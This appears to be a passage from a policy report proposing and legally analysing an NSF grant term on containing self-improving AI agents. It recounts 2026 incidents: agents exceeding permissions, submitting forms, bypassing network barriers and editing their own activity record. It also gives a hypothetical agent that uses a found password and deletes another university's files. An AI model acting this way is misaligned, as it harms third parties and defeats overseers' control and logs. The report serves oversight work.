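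> **Illustration only: AI agents and self-improving AI agents**
>
> a. *Scope.* An agent is an AI system that acts on a computer without a person approving each action. A self-improving agent is one that also changes its own code, instructions, tools or training, or builds its successor, and carries the changes into later runs before a person has read them. An agent is not self-improving if it changes only settings or model weights, using a procedure that people wrote and the agent cannot alter. Clause f applies to every agent in the project. The other clauses apply to self-improving agents.
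>
> b. *Plan.* Before the first run, the recipient must have a written plan that lists everything the agent can reach and names at least two people who can stop it. A qualified person outside the project must approve the plan, and approve it again whenever the project changes the underlying model. The recipient must give the plan to everyone who works with the agent, and to NSF on request.
>
> c. *Outside access.* Technical barriers must keep the agent within the plan's limits, and the recipient must test them before the first run. The agent may have open access to the internet only if NSF approves the plan in writing.
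>
> d. *Logs.* The recipient must record the agent's commands, network connections and changes to itself in a place that the agent cannot alter. It must check the record weekly for connections outside the plan, and keep it for three years after the project ends.
>
> e. *Stopping.* A run must stop automatically if the agent tries to exceed the plan's limits or reaches its spending limit, or if logging fails. A person named in the plan must find the cause before restarting it.
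>
> f. *Incidents.* If an agent affects people, accounts or computers that it had no permission to affect, the recipient must stop the agent and notify NSF within three business days of discovery. It must notify those affected as soon as it can identify them, and send NSF a full account within 30 days. This duty applies even if the project is on schedule.
>
> g. *Release.* Before anyone releases code or model weights that the agent produced, a qualified person outside the project must test them and record the result. This clause does not restrict the publication of findings.
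>
> h. *Partners.* The recipient must include these requirements in any subaward under which a partner runs agents.

A trigger based on autonomy is easier to judge in advance than one based on capability, because a PI knows whether a person will approve the agent's actions and read its changes. If NSF had instead based the trigger on capability, such as an agent's score on a programming test, an agent might be exempt in March and covered in June, since the purpose of a self-improvement project is to raise the score. NSF would also need a new test every time agents mastered the old one.

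Network access is better as something to limit and test than as the trigger, though it would also be a simple trigger. In four of Anthropic's incidents, staff believed that the models had no internet connection. A university in the same position would have concluded that the term didn't apply.

The 2026 accidents expose a weakness in the definition. They all involved ordinary agents, so a term limited to self-improving agents would have missed them. The accidents are good evidence for requiring barriers, logs and notices, but weaker evidence that self-improvement deserves its own rules. The case for those extra rules rests on Zhang and colleagues' warning about faults that grow over generations, and on the volume of machine-written code that nobody reads. Clause f therefore covers every agent, while the more expensive clauses cover only agents that change themselves.

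Like Term 17, clause b leaves the plan with the university, but it adds an outside approver, as Term 41 does. The approver could be someone in the university's computer security office, a professor in another department or, at a small college, a colleague at another institution. A standing committee would be more consistent but slower, and some colleges would have too few projects to justify one.

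The plan needs a second approval when the model changes because a laboratory can quickly make its agent stronger by connecting it to a newer model, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough as models improved, which is the mistake this clause is meant to prevent.

**Outside access.** Anthropic had forbidden Claude Haiku 4.5 to open or use accounts, buy things, give out personal details or send anything destructive. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). AISI's agents had similarly not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the technical report quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service. No PI can list every harmful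 action in advance, so clause c relies on technical barriers.

Barriers fail too, as the link-shortening trick shows. Testing them before the first run would catch the simplest failure, an open connection that everyone believes is closed. The test takes a few minutes and might have prevented all four of Anthropic's security incidents.

Under this condition, NSF could approve open internet access, much as Term 41 allows rare exceptions. Some projects need open access, for instance to study how agents behave on real websites, but PIs would have to explain why a limited list of sites isn't enough. AISI now also requires a justification before giving agents internet access.

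**Logs.** One of Anthropic's four security incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. Its July search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set from runs that turned out to have had internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for simple signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

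No university laboratory will do anything on this scale, but the first stage is an ordinary text search. A graduate student could write a script that lists every connection to an address outside the plan. A weekly check might have found the murder tip in days rather than months. The requirement to keep the record where the agent can't alter it comes from the AISI case, in which the agent edited its own public activity.

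**Stopping.** The stopping rule resembles a system that Anthropic describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A university could get much of the benefit from a simpler rule that ends the run when the agent tries an address that isn't on the list.

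A false alarm can waste a night's computing, for example when an agent stops at two in the morning because of a mistyped address. After a few such nights, a student may be tempted to loosen the limits. Clause b makes that harder because someone outside the project has approved the plan that sets them. Organisations with more at stake have accepted longer interruptions. After its July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

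**Incident notice.** AISI discovered its incident on the morning of 28 July, stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and published its account on 4 August, along with a 35-page technical report. Three business days should be enough for a university to send NSF a short email. A one-day limit would require some universities to report over a weekend, before they knew what had happened. Term 49's limit of ten business days would be too long if the agent had taken passwords or left accounts that other agents could use.

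A reporting deadline that starts at discovery never begins for a laboratory that doesn't look for problems. Anthropic published its October report nine business days after it found the Philadelphia tip, so it would have met even a ten-day deadline. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Only the weekly log check addresses slow detection, and this draft doesn't apply it to ordinary agents.

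Clause f covers only actions that get past the barriers. If the university also had to report every blocked attempt, NSF would receive many trivial notices and could easily miss the serious ones. The clause also omits the Term 49 provision that NSF may replace the PI after reviewing a notice. That threat makes sense for harassment, but it would give PIs a reason not to report accidents.

**Release.** Item 60 of GC-1 encourages universities to share software, but clause g would delay sharing work that an agent produced. Term 36 is a partial precedent. Although NSF expects its grants to produce research that anyone can publish, a PI who worries that results might be classifiable should promptly notify the program officer. Clause g covers only code and model weights, which other people can run, and does not apply to papers.

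The outside tester might check whether a released version still respects file permissions, or whether it tries to open network connections that its task doesn't need. These checks will miss subtle faults, and the person willing to do them for free may be a friend of the PI. A written record at least lets later users see what the tester checked.

### Four projects under the draft

The table applies the draft to four common kinds of project, alongside two simpler triggers that NSF might prefer.

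| Project | Illustrative term | Trigger based on training compute | Trigger based on internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hyperparameter search | Not covered | Often covered | Rarely covered |
| Agent that rewrites its own scaffolding code | Fully covered | Not covered | Covered only if the laboratory allows access |
| Agent that trains a successor model | Usually fully covered | Depends on the size of the model and the year | Covered only if the laboratory allows access |
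| Commercial coding assistant | Incident notice only, with some awkward exceptions | Not covered | Usually covered |

The draft exempts automatic hyperparameter search, which a loose definition of self-improvement would include. Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training a model, such as how large a step the model takes after each mistake. A search program runs unattended, trying many combinations and keeping the one that scores best. The draft exempts it because it changes only settings and can't rewrite the search.

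The exemption doesn't depend on the number of possible changes. A search with ten options for each of 20 settings has 10^20 combinations, too many for anyone to read, but none of them can delete a file. The exemption also applies to a robot that keeps learning from its falls by a fixed method, and to most ordinary training. It no longer applies if a language model writes new training code at each step of the search. The condition then covers the project if the changes carry over to later runs without anyone reading them.

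Some agents rewrite their own scaffolding, the code around the language model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Such an agent acts without approval, changes its own code and passes the changes on, so every part of the term applies. Even a laboratory as careful as Zhang and colleagues' would need a written plan, an outside approver, a weekly check of the logs, and an outside test before publishing the evolved agents.

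The PI could avoid most of the term's requirements by having a person read each change before the next run. If the experiment lasts 80 rounds and each change takes half an hour to read (an invented figure), this takes 40 hours. That would be a good result, since the term is mostly meant to get a person to read the changes. But NSF can't easily tell whether someone read them or just clicked "approve" 80 times. Reading every change also becomes impractical when an agent makes thousands of them.

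The definition is too narrow for agents like Live-SWE-Agent, which make new tools during a task. If those tools disappear when the task ends, no change carries into a later run, and only the incident clause applies. Yet the agent may spend several hours running programs that nobody has read. If NSF dropped the phrase about later runs, any agent that writes itself a small script would count as self-improving, and most coding agents do that.

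**An agent that trains a successor.** The draft condition fully covers an agent that writes training code, picks examples and produces a new version of the model it runs on. Human review can't exempt this work, because people can't learn how a model will behave by reading a file of billions of numbers. The outside test before release therefore matters more here than for scaffolding, where a reader can also inspect the code.

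Clause a leaves a loophole for an agent that writes its own training examples but cannot edit the training script, which people wrote. The changes affect only weights and follow a procedure that people wrote, so the agent doesn't count as self-improving, even though it has great influence over its successor. NSF could close the loophole by covering any agent that chooses its own training data, but this would also cover many harmless learning robots, which choose their data by moving around.

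The draft would also miss an agent that carries out AI research on unrelated models. An agent that trains 500 image classifiers overnight without supervision changes neither itself nor its successor, but it raises many of the same practical risks, including open networks, shared passwords and large bills. A broader definition would cover agents that train any AI system, but it would also include much of applied machine learning.

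Suppose a chemistry student asks a commercial coding assistant to clean up a data-analysis program. The assistant is an agent because it runs commands by itself, but the vendor decides when to update it, so the laboratory would not have to write a plan. Only the incident clause would apply. If the assistant wiped another group's files, the university would have to notify NSF, which seems reasonable whatever the subject of the grant.

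Some assistants keep notes for themselves and read them at the start of the next session. Under a literal reading, such an assistant is changing its own instructions and carrying the change into later runs, so the full term might apply to thousands of chemists who use one. NSF could exempt the standard memory features of commercial products, though a commercial assistant may well be more capable than anything the laboratory could build.

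The opposite problem arises if a student sets the assistant to improve the laboratory's own agent in a loop overnight. Neither system changes itself, so the draft doesn't cover them, even though together they do what the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A sentence added to clause a could fix this by treating AI systems that a project connects in this way as a single agent.

### How a compute threshold ages

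A threshold for computing power is easy for an administrator to check, but it could miss this kind of research and restrict unrelated work. A laboratory that rewrites scaffolding may do no training at all, and most of the computing happens at the company that runs the underlying model, where the university can't measure it. A physicist who trains a large simulation model could exceed the limit without using an agent.

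A fixed limit on computing hours would also go out of date. Suppose NSF sets the limit at 10,000 hours on a graphics processor, and better chips and methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year (both figures are invented). When the rule begins, it covers a project that takes 16,000 hours to train a successor model. A year later, another laboratory can repeat the project in 8,000 hours and is exempt. After three years, the length of many grants, it takes 2,000. By then the rule would exempt projects that would have needed almost eight times the limit when it began.

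NSF already uses fixed dollar thresholds elsewhere. The pollution rules in Term 39, for example, generally apply to awards above $150,000. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a dollar threshold loses half its value in about 23 years, while the compute threshold in this example loses half in one year. NSF revises GC-1 often enough to lower the compute threshold every year, but someone with technical knowledge would have to choose the new figure.

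A spending limit for each run works better as a safety measure than as a trigger. Under clause e, each laboratory sets the amount in its plan, so it can choose a figure that suits its experiment and change it when prices fall.

### Adopting an outside standard

With a good outside standard, NSF could replace most of the draft with two sentences like those in Term 38. Experts would keep the standard current, and universities wouldn't have to interpret "qualified" or "technical barriers" in a grant condition themselves.

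The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It could help a university decide who is responsible for AI risks, but it is general and doesn't specify how to contain an agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST and already works with DARPA on AI Forge, would be a good choice to write more specific guidance.

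AISI's sandboxing guidelines, which recommend matching the sandbox to the design of each test, are closer to what a laboratory needs. But AISI wrote them for people who evaluate AI models, and as a British body it has no duty to consult American universities before changing them. Under Term 38, revisions apply as published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, so universities get public notice. NSF could adopt a particular edition of the AISI guidelines and review it every year.

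The July incident also shows the risk of adopting common practice too early. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and AISI considered its choices common across the field. If NSF had adopted the prevailing practice in June, it would have approved the arrangement that failed in July. A term written today should therefore set out a few duties unlikely to change, such as listing what an agent can reach and reporting accidents, and leave technical details to a document that NSF can easily replace.

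Stanford HAI's questions for reviewers and the risk statement in section 10343 would apply earlier. Either could provide the first version of the plan in clause b, so a PI writes it only once.

NSF's June draft contains another useful model, a pilot called Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST). According to the University of Michigan, some proposals that NSF might previously have returned without review over national security concerns would instead go through a process to reduce the risk. A similar process for agent research could settle the plan before the award, when a PI can still add isolated machines to the budget and NSF can still refuse open internet access.

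## The legal authority for a new condition and the steps to adopt it

NSF probably has the legal power to put a safety term for AI agents into its grants without a new law. It could add one to a single award within weeks and to all new grants within months. A university could challenge parts of the illustrative term in court, and OMB would have to approve some of the record-keeping requirements. The bigger obstacle is that NSF's leaders don't seem to want such a term.

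### Where the power comes from

The National Science Foundation Act of 1950 directed NSF to promote science and advance the nation's health, prosperity and welfare, and let it make contracts or other arrangements for research that serves those purposes. The Act did not mention safety conditions, but an agency that can decide whether to fund an experiment can usually set the terms, as long as they fit its statute. A condition that keeps publicly funded AI agents out of other people's computers would fit, because it plainly serves the public welfare.

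A university that opposed the condition would argue that such general words can't support detailed rules about logs and network access. That argument has been stronger since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But NSF adopted its harassment rule (Term 49) in 2018 without a specific order from Congress, and containing an experiment is at least as close to NSF's purposes as preventing harassment is.

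The Act also makes the National Science Board responsible for NSF's policies. The Board's members lost their posts in April 2026, but NSF still issued new editions of GC-1 on 29 May and 31 July, so a new award term apparently doesn't need a Board vote.

Two sections of the Uniform Guidance deal with award conditions, and a grants officer could easily cite the wrong one. A containment requirement belongs under 2 CFR 200.211, which requires an agency to include in each award any terms that go beyond its general ones. The agency should also publish those terms in its funding calls where practicable.

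The other section, 2 CFR 200.208, is for recipients that look like poor managers of federal money. The agency considers factors such as the recipient's compliance record and ability to meet the project's goals. It can then pay only by reimbursement, demand extra reports or require more approvals. It must explain the reason for the condition and how the recipient can get it lifted, and it must lift the condition promptly once the recipient fixes the problem.

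A university with clean audits might want to run a self-editing agent on an open network. The hazard comes from the experiment, and nothing in the university's record justifies a condition under 200.208. If the grants officer cites that section anyway, the university can argue that it has no problem to fix and that NSF must remove the condition. The section would suit a university that has already had an accident. NSF could then require the laboratory to get NSF's approval before each new run until it shows that its sandbox is secure.

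OMB has proposed to widen 200.208. According to UC Office of the President's *University of California System Comments on Draft NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026), agencies could impose conditions on a whole programme after finding "elevated programmatic risk", which OMB did not define. NSF could then easily justify a rule on AI agents, but it could just as easily justify conditions unrelated to safety. The university system accepts extra conditions that are proportionate to a documented risk in a particular award. It wants written reasons, time to respond and a way to get the condition removed. The illustrative term comes fairly close to this, since a fact about the project triggers it and a PI can avoid most of it by having someone read each change.

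### Orders from Congress

The safest basis for a condition is a direct order from Congress. A 2023 law banned the use of federal money for certain foreign-made drones from 22 December 2025, and two weeks before that date NSF told universities how the ban applied to them. Terms 22 and 23 of GC-1, on unpaid taxes and criminal convictions, come from annual spending laws. One sentence in a spending bill could therefore create a safety condition, though Congress would have to renew it every year.

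Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act is the closest Congress has come to ordering such a condition, but it covers what applicants write in their proposals and doesn't direct NSF to create an award term. NSF's lawyers could still cite it as evidence that Congress considers foreseeable harm from research to be NSF's responsibility. The university's lawyer could argue from the same section that Congress considered the problem and chose a statement with voluntary updates over a binding duty. NSF's reading is probably better, because Congress did not forbid stricter conditions.

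### What the Constitution allows

The Supreme Court has limited the conditions that the federal government can attach to its money, mainly in cases about states.

In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities sued under a federal funding law that included a list of patients' rights. The Court compared federal funding to a contract. A state can accept a condition only if it knows about it, so Congress has to state conditions unambiguously, and it had not done so in this law.

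In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Under the Court's tests, the spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear, related to the federal interest in the programme, and consistent with the rest of the Constitution. The financial pressure must also stop short of compulsion.

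*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned private organisations that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress had required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement because the government may choose what speech it funds, but may not use the funding to control what recipients say outside the programme.

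These limits don't protect every university equally.

| Limit | State university | Private university | The illustrative term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear notice | Applies | Applies, by analogy with a contract | Mostly clear, with a few vague words |
| Related to the purpose of the money | Applies | Uncertain, but the condition must still fit NSF's statute | Passes |
| No compulsion | Applies | Probably doesn't apply in this form | Passes easily |
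| No control of speech outside the project | Protects the researchers, but probably not the university itself | Applies | Passes if NSF narrows the release clause |

*Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) is evidence that clear notice protects private recipients, because the Supreme Court applied the contract comparison to a private physical therapy business. The third column is marked "uncertain" because the Court designed the *Dole* tests to protect states from Congress, and a private university has no comparable claim to independence. A state university is part of a state government, and several courts have held that governments have no First Amendment rights of their own. Its professors do have these rights. University of California researchers, for instance, won a ruling that the administration likely violated the First Amendment by canceling their grants, and the Supreme Court left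 that ruling in place on 16 November, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026).

The clarity test is the most likely to cause trouble. A university might reasonably be unsure who counts as a "qualified" outside approver, or whether a commercial assistant that keeps notes for itself is changing its own instructions. NSF doesn't have to settle every case in advance, since the Court accepted in *Bennett v. Kentucky Department of Education* (1985) that the government can't foresee every ambiguity. But NSF would be wise to publish examples, including unclear cases.

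Clear notice also means that the government may not surprise recipients with conditions after they have accepted the money. A revised GC-1 applies to an existing grant only when the university accepts more money, which it can refuse. But a PI with three doctoral students halfway through their degrees can't realistically turn down the next instalment. NSF could reduce this problem by giving existing projects six months to comply.

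The relatedness test is easier to meet because every clause concerns agents in the funded project. A condition covering every agent on campus, regardless of who paid for it, would be much weaker. Compulsion is not a serious objection either. The University of California system received about $560 million in NSF awards in fiscal year 2025, about 8 percent of its more than $7 billion in annual research. The safety term would affect only the few of those awards that involve agents.

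The release clause comes closest to restricting speech. Some federal courts have treated source code as protected expression, and the clause makes a laboratory wait for an outside test before publishing code that an agent produced. The clause is easier to defend because it does not cover papers and because the tester records a result but cannot forbid publication. However, the draft carelessly covers release by "anyone" and has no end date, so a former student who improved the agent with a company's money two years later might appear to need an outside test. NSF should limit the clause to code that the agent produced with NSF funds.

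NSF also has to give reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. A page explaining the 2026 accidents, the likely costs and the reasons for treating self-improving agents differently would make the term much harder to overturn.

### The paperwork law

The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about grants from the usual requirement to invite public comment. NSF normally asks for comments because of the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that act, an agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more people or organisations must first publish its plan for 60 days of public comment, then send it to OMB for approval, with another 30 days for comment. OMB's approval lasts up to three years.

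"Collecting information" here includes ordering people to keep records or give information to third parties. The government can't penalise anyone for ignoring such an order if the order lacks a valid OMB approval number. This affects much of the illustrative term.

| Clause | Duty | Does it need OMB's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| b | Write a plan and give it to NSF on request | Yes |
| c | Build and test technical barriers | No, except for the request to NSF for open internet access |
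| d | Keep logs for three years | Yes |
| e | Stop a run automatically | No |
| f | Stop the agent after an incident, and notify NSF and those affected | Yes, for the notices |
| g | Test code before release and record the result | Yes, for the record |

NSF could therefore require universities to build the barriers and the automatic stop as soon as it adopted the term, and add the other duties once OMB approved them. It could plausibly argue that its existing approval for award reports already covers incident notices, but relying on that argument would be risky. OMB can give emergency approval for up to 180 days, without the normal comment periods, if waiting would probably cause public harm. An accident like AISI's in an NSF-funded laboratory would be a good reason to request it.

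The extra burden would be small by NSF's standards. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that applicants spend an average of 120 hours on each of about 43,000 proposals a year, or 5.16 million hours. If 300 projects a year each needed 100 hours of work on plans, logs and notices (both figures are invented), that would add 30,000 hours, or 0.6 percent. A hundred hours is still a lot for a small laboratory, and universities would probably raise this in their comments.

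### Three routes

Adding a special condition to one award notice is the quickest route. It might take a few weeks, mostly for discussion with the university's lawyers, and needs no public comment. It needs no OMB approval as long as NSF applies it to fewer than ten universities. But it works only if somebody notices the hazard in each award. Universities will also face inconsistent rules if every grants officer writes a different version, so NSF should agree on standard wording before it first uses such a condition.

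The next route is a policy notice that amends the PAPPG. NSF issued Supplement 1, with 16 revisions, on 8 December 2025 and Supplement 2 on 22 January 2026. Each took effect the day it was issued. NSF said it uses such notices to advance the administration's priorities, implement statutes, record existing practice and deal with time-sensitive matters. A response to a serious accident would fit the last purpose.

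The same-day effect is a little misleading, because NSF had asked for comments on many of these policies in December 2024, but nobody has commented on a term for AI agents. A notice amends only the PAPPG, which binds a university through the award terms. On 31 July 2026, almost eight months after the notice, NSF changed two terms of GC-1 to match Supplement 1. A safety notice would do more if NSF reissued GC-1 on the same day.

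Any safety notice would also have to address Supplement 2. The PAPPG used to encourage researchers to share software. NSF now expects them to share it publicly, and applicants must justify exceptions in the data management plan submitted with the proposal. NSF's examples of good reasons for an exception do not include danger to the public, and neither do those in Item 60 of GC-1. Under this text, a PI who discovers in the second year that an agent is unsafe to release would have a weak case for withholding it. The release clause would prevail if NSF put it in GC-1, which overrides the PAPPG, but adding safety to the list of exceptions would be simpler.

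NSF could also add the condition by issuing a new edition of GC-1 without a policy notice. It produced its last two editions nine weeks apart. If NSF added a safety term in March 2027, a five-year grant that pays out every September would come under it that September, while a grant that paid everything at the start might never do so. NSF would also have to change the separate general conditions for cooperative agreements to cover the programmable cloud laboratories.

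A full revision with public comment is the slowest route, but it reaches the most people because it can change both the instructions to applicants and the duties of recipients. NSF can also seek public comment on a single term. It published the harassment term for comment in March 2018 and put it into effect that October.

| Route | Whom it reaches | Public comment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special condition | One project | None | Weeks |
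| Policy notice | New awards | None at the time | Immediate once NSF issues it, but new paperwork needs approval |
| New edition of GC-1 | New grants, and old ones when they get more money | None, unless it adds new paperwork | Nine weeks between the last two editions |
| One term with comment | New grants, and old ones when they get more money | One or two rounds | About seven months for the harassment term |
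| Full revision | All applicants and recipients | 60 days, then 30 | Seven months to more than two years |

### The history of the draft GFA

The wide range in the last row comes from the Draft GFA, whose history began well before the draft appeared.

- **12 December 2024:** NSF asks for comments on a new PAPPG.
- **August 2025:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14332 on federal grantmaking.
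- **8 December 2025:** NSF postpones the new PAPPG because the order requires OMB to rewrite the Uniform Guidance.
- **29 May 2026:** OMB proposes its rewrite.
- **24 June 2026:** NSF publishes the Draft GFA, which it built from the 2024 draft and parts of OMB's proposal.
- **24 August 2026:** The first comment period closes, with more than 3,000 comments.
- **28 October 2026:** NSF publishes a revised draft.
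- **27 November 2026:** The second comment period closes.
- **Early 2027:** NSF plans to put the GFA into effect.

The process will have taken seven to nine months from June if NSF keeps to its plan, and more than two years from the first draft. In slides from July, NSF (2026) gave its target as early to mid fiscal year 2027, which could stretch into spring. OMB's approval for the existing rules ran until 30 November, but an agency that applies for renewal in time can keep using its forms while OMB decides.

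Much of the delay came from tying the draft to an unfinished OMB rule. The American Council on Education (2026) and other higher education associations objected that NSF was adopting parts of OMB's proposal before the text was final. The University of California system pointed out that universities might have to rewrite their policies and retrain staff more than once if OMB changed or withdrew its rule. NSF removed those parts in October. A safety term based on NSF's own statute would not have this problem.

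The second comment period has closed, so it is probably too late to add a full safety term to this revision of the GFA. NSF can still make changes in response to comments, but a new duty that nobody had a chance to discuss would invite a legal challenge. NSF revises the GFA at least every three years, and the next scheduled revision would come around the start of 2030. Self-improving agents will presumably look very different by then, so a supplement to the GFA is the more realistic option.

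NSF has announced that it will forbid NSF-funded collaboration with certain restricted foreign organisations and their employees once the GFA takes effect, and will require certifications from researchers and universities. In its comments, the university system also asked NSF to adopt a standard of reasonable diligence, so that a university would not be liable for a connection it could not have discovered. A safety term needs a similar standard. A university that has set up proper barriers and checks its logs should not be in breach because a student secretly ran an agent on a rented cloud machine.

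### Executive Order 14332 and OMB's rule

In Executive Order 14332, the president told agencies to have senior political appointees review new awards and check that the awards advance his priorities. He also told agencies not to fund initiatives that "compromise public safety". The phrase seems to be a catch-all at the end of a list about race, sex and immigration, but NSF could cite it in support of containing AI agents.

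OMB's proposed rule would write much of the order into the Uniform Guidance. According to van Deelen, political appointees would gain power to approve grants, and agencies could end active grants because the agencies' priorities had changed. OMB would also limit spending on publication fees and international collaboration. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) counted almost half a million submissions in response to the rule by July, and opponents threatened to sue.

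OMB had planned to put the rule into effect on 1 October 2026, but Congress blocked it, at least temporarily, in the stopgap law that keeps the government funded. Under section 157, OMB may not issue or finalise this rule or a substantially similar one until after 11 December, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). The law passed by 370 votes to 48 in the House and 90 to 6 in the Senate, as reported by APPA, an association of public power utilities. Those votes were on the whole spending law, so they don't measure opposition to the grants rule.

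The rule's future depends on what Congress does by 11 December. *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses*, from the think tank Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, calls for a ban in the spending bill for the rest of the fiscal year. AIBS also wants Congress to stop individual agencies from adopting parts of the rule, as some are already doing.

If the block lapses and OMB finalises the rule, NSF's decision to drop it from the GFA may not protect universities for long. FASEB notes that the revised draft cites the termination sections of the Uniform Guidance without specifying a version, so OMB's changes could apply to NSF grants automatically. If the same applied to 200.208, a grants officer would gain the broad "programmatic risk" power. That would make a safety condition easier to impose, but the condition would rest on a rule that most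 universities want a court to strike down.

### What Term 35 shows about speed

NSF has shown that it can add a condition quickly when the president wants one. Term 35 of GC-1, which used to cover only the main civil rights laws, now also requires universities to certify that they don't "operate any programs that advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in violation of federal anti-discrimination laws, or take part in a "discriminatory prohibited boycott". If a university runs such a programme, NSF reserves the right to end its awards and recover all the money.

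The term cites an executive order of 29 January 2025. The first edition of GC-1 after that date took effect on 19 May 2025, and NSF did not list the certification among its changes in July 2026, so the certification entered GC-1 in May 2025 or May 2026. The earlier date is more likely, and would mean that NSF added the certification less than four months after the order. NSF is more than two years late with the risk statements that Congress ordered in section 10343. The difference suggests that presidential support speeds NSF up more than a statutory deadline does.

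Courts have disagreed about certifications of this kind, which stem from an executive order of 21 January 2025. A federal judge in Maryland blocked the requirement a month later. The Fourth Circuit appeals court let the requirement take effect again in March 2025 and overturned the judge's order in February 2026. It reasoned that the certification only requires recipients to obey existing law, and that nobody has a right to run an illegal programme.

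In 2025, a judge in Illinois blocked the Labor Department's version of the certification in a case brought by Chicago Women in Trades, which trains women for construction work. He relied on *Alliance for Open Society*, because the certification covered programmes that the grant did not pay for and recipients could not tell which programmes the government thought illegal. In *King County v. Turner* (2025), a judge in Washington State blocked similar conditions on housing and transport grants, largely because Congress had not authorised them.

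| Feature | Term 35 certification | Illustrative safety term |
|---|---|---|
| Activities covered | Any programme at the university | Agents in the funded project |
| Clarity | No definition of a "discriminatory prohibited boycott" | Defines an agent and a self-improving agent, with some hard cases |
| Source | Executive orders and existing civil rights law | NSF's general powers, with some support from section 10343 |
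| Effect of a false statement | Possible triple damages for defrauding the government | No certification |

The safety term is stronger on the two points that troubled the Illinois judge. It is more open to challenge on the point that decided *King County*, because NSF would be relying on general powers. But the departments in that case had attached conditions unrelated to housing or transport, while the safety term is about how to carry out the research.

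### Whether anyone wants it

The White House has supported research on controlling AI systems while opposing many rules about them. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 recommended research on interpretability, control and robustness, the three subjects that AI Forge now funds. In December 2025 the president told agencies to consider withholding some discretionary grants from states whose AI laws conflict with his policy. The administration is willing to use grant conditions in AI policy, but in this case it used them to discourage regulation.

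The Action Plan's recommendation on synthetic DNA helps the case for a safety term. It calls for every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and for a means of enforcing this instead of relying on universities' assurances. The condition is meant partly to stop AI from helping people make pathogens, so an official who accepts it has little reason in principle to reject one on containing AI agents. But DNA screening applies to purchases, whereas the safety term would slow down AI research, which the White House wants to speed up.

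NSF's leaders have been moving towards fewer and simpler requirements, and the agency's public statements on the GFA have stressed plain language and lower burdens. A smaller staff would also have to read the incident notices. A short term with a narrow trigger would fit that approach better than the illustration's eight clauses. NSF might begin with the incident notice alone, which would add almost no work for a careful laboratory, and the agency would learn how often accidents happen.

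Congress is a less likely source of a new condition. No bill seems to propose a containment condition for NSF grants. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of the models trained with the most computing power to submit to government testing, regardless of who funded the work. Most university projects on self-improving agents would fall far below its computing threshold. Congress is due to adjourn a week after the spending deadline, and any bill it hasn't passed by the start of January will lapse.

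Universities have spent 2026 fighting conditions that they regard as political, and many would see a rule on AI agents as another one. NSF would be more likely to persuade them if it published the term for comment even where the law didn't require it, as it did with its harassment term. A comment period would add several months, but it would let computer scientists point out if a definition accidentally covered common coding assistants.

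## Monitoring a condition and penalising a breach

If a university broke a safety term, NSF could stop paying, end the grant and start proceedings to exclude a researcher from all federal funding. Detecting a breach is harder, because NSF's routine checks cover spending and written reports. It would most likely learn of a hidden accident from somebody who was there.

Suppose NSF awards a university $600,000 over three years, starting on 1 September, for the self-improving agent in the earlier examples, and puts the illustrative term in the award. In March of the second year, a graduate student who is short of computing time moves the agent from its isolated machines to the department cluster. Over a weekend the agent finds a stored password, logs in to a server at another university and deletes files to make room for its own. The student tells the PI, who moves the agent back and asks everyone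 to keep quiet, so the administrators who accepted the grant don't hear about it.

### How NSF could find out

The PI's annual report is the first opportunity to detect a breach. Under Term 14 of GC-1, it is due at least 90 days before the budget year ends, in this case by 2 June, and the program officer has to approve it. The standard federal form has a section on problems, with questions about changes in the use of animals, human subjects and biohazards but none about software. The PI can fill the report with test scores. The main safeguard is that the PI certifies on submission that the report's statements are "true and complete". A PI who writes that the agent ran on isolated machines all year has made a false statement to the government, but one who leaves out the accident could argue that no question covered it.

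An accident in the summer might not belong in any report. If the agent had escaped in July, the grantee would already have submitted the second-year report, and NSF wants the final report to cover only the last budget year.

Under Term 31, NSF, its Inspector General and Congress's audit office can see any records pertinent to the award and can interview the university's staff. In this case, the cluster's logs and a half-hour interview with the student would probably show what happened, but somebody would have to know to ask. Term 31 also requires the university to keep its records for three years after the grant's accounts close, but it doesn't require the university to create logs.

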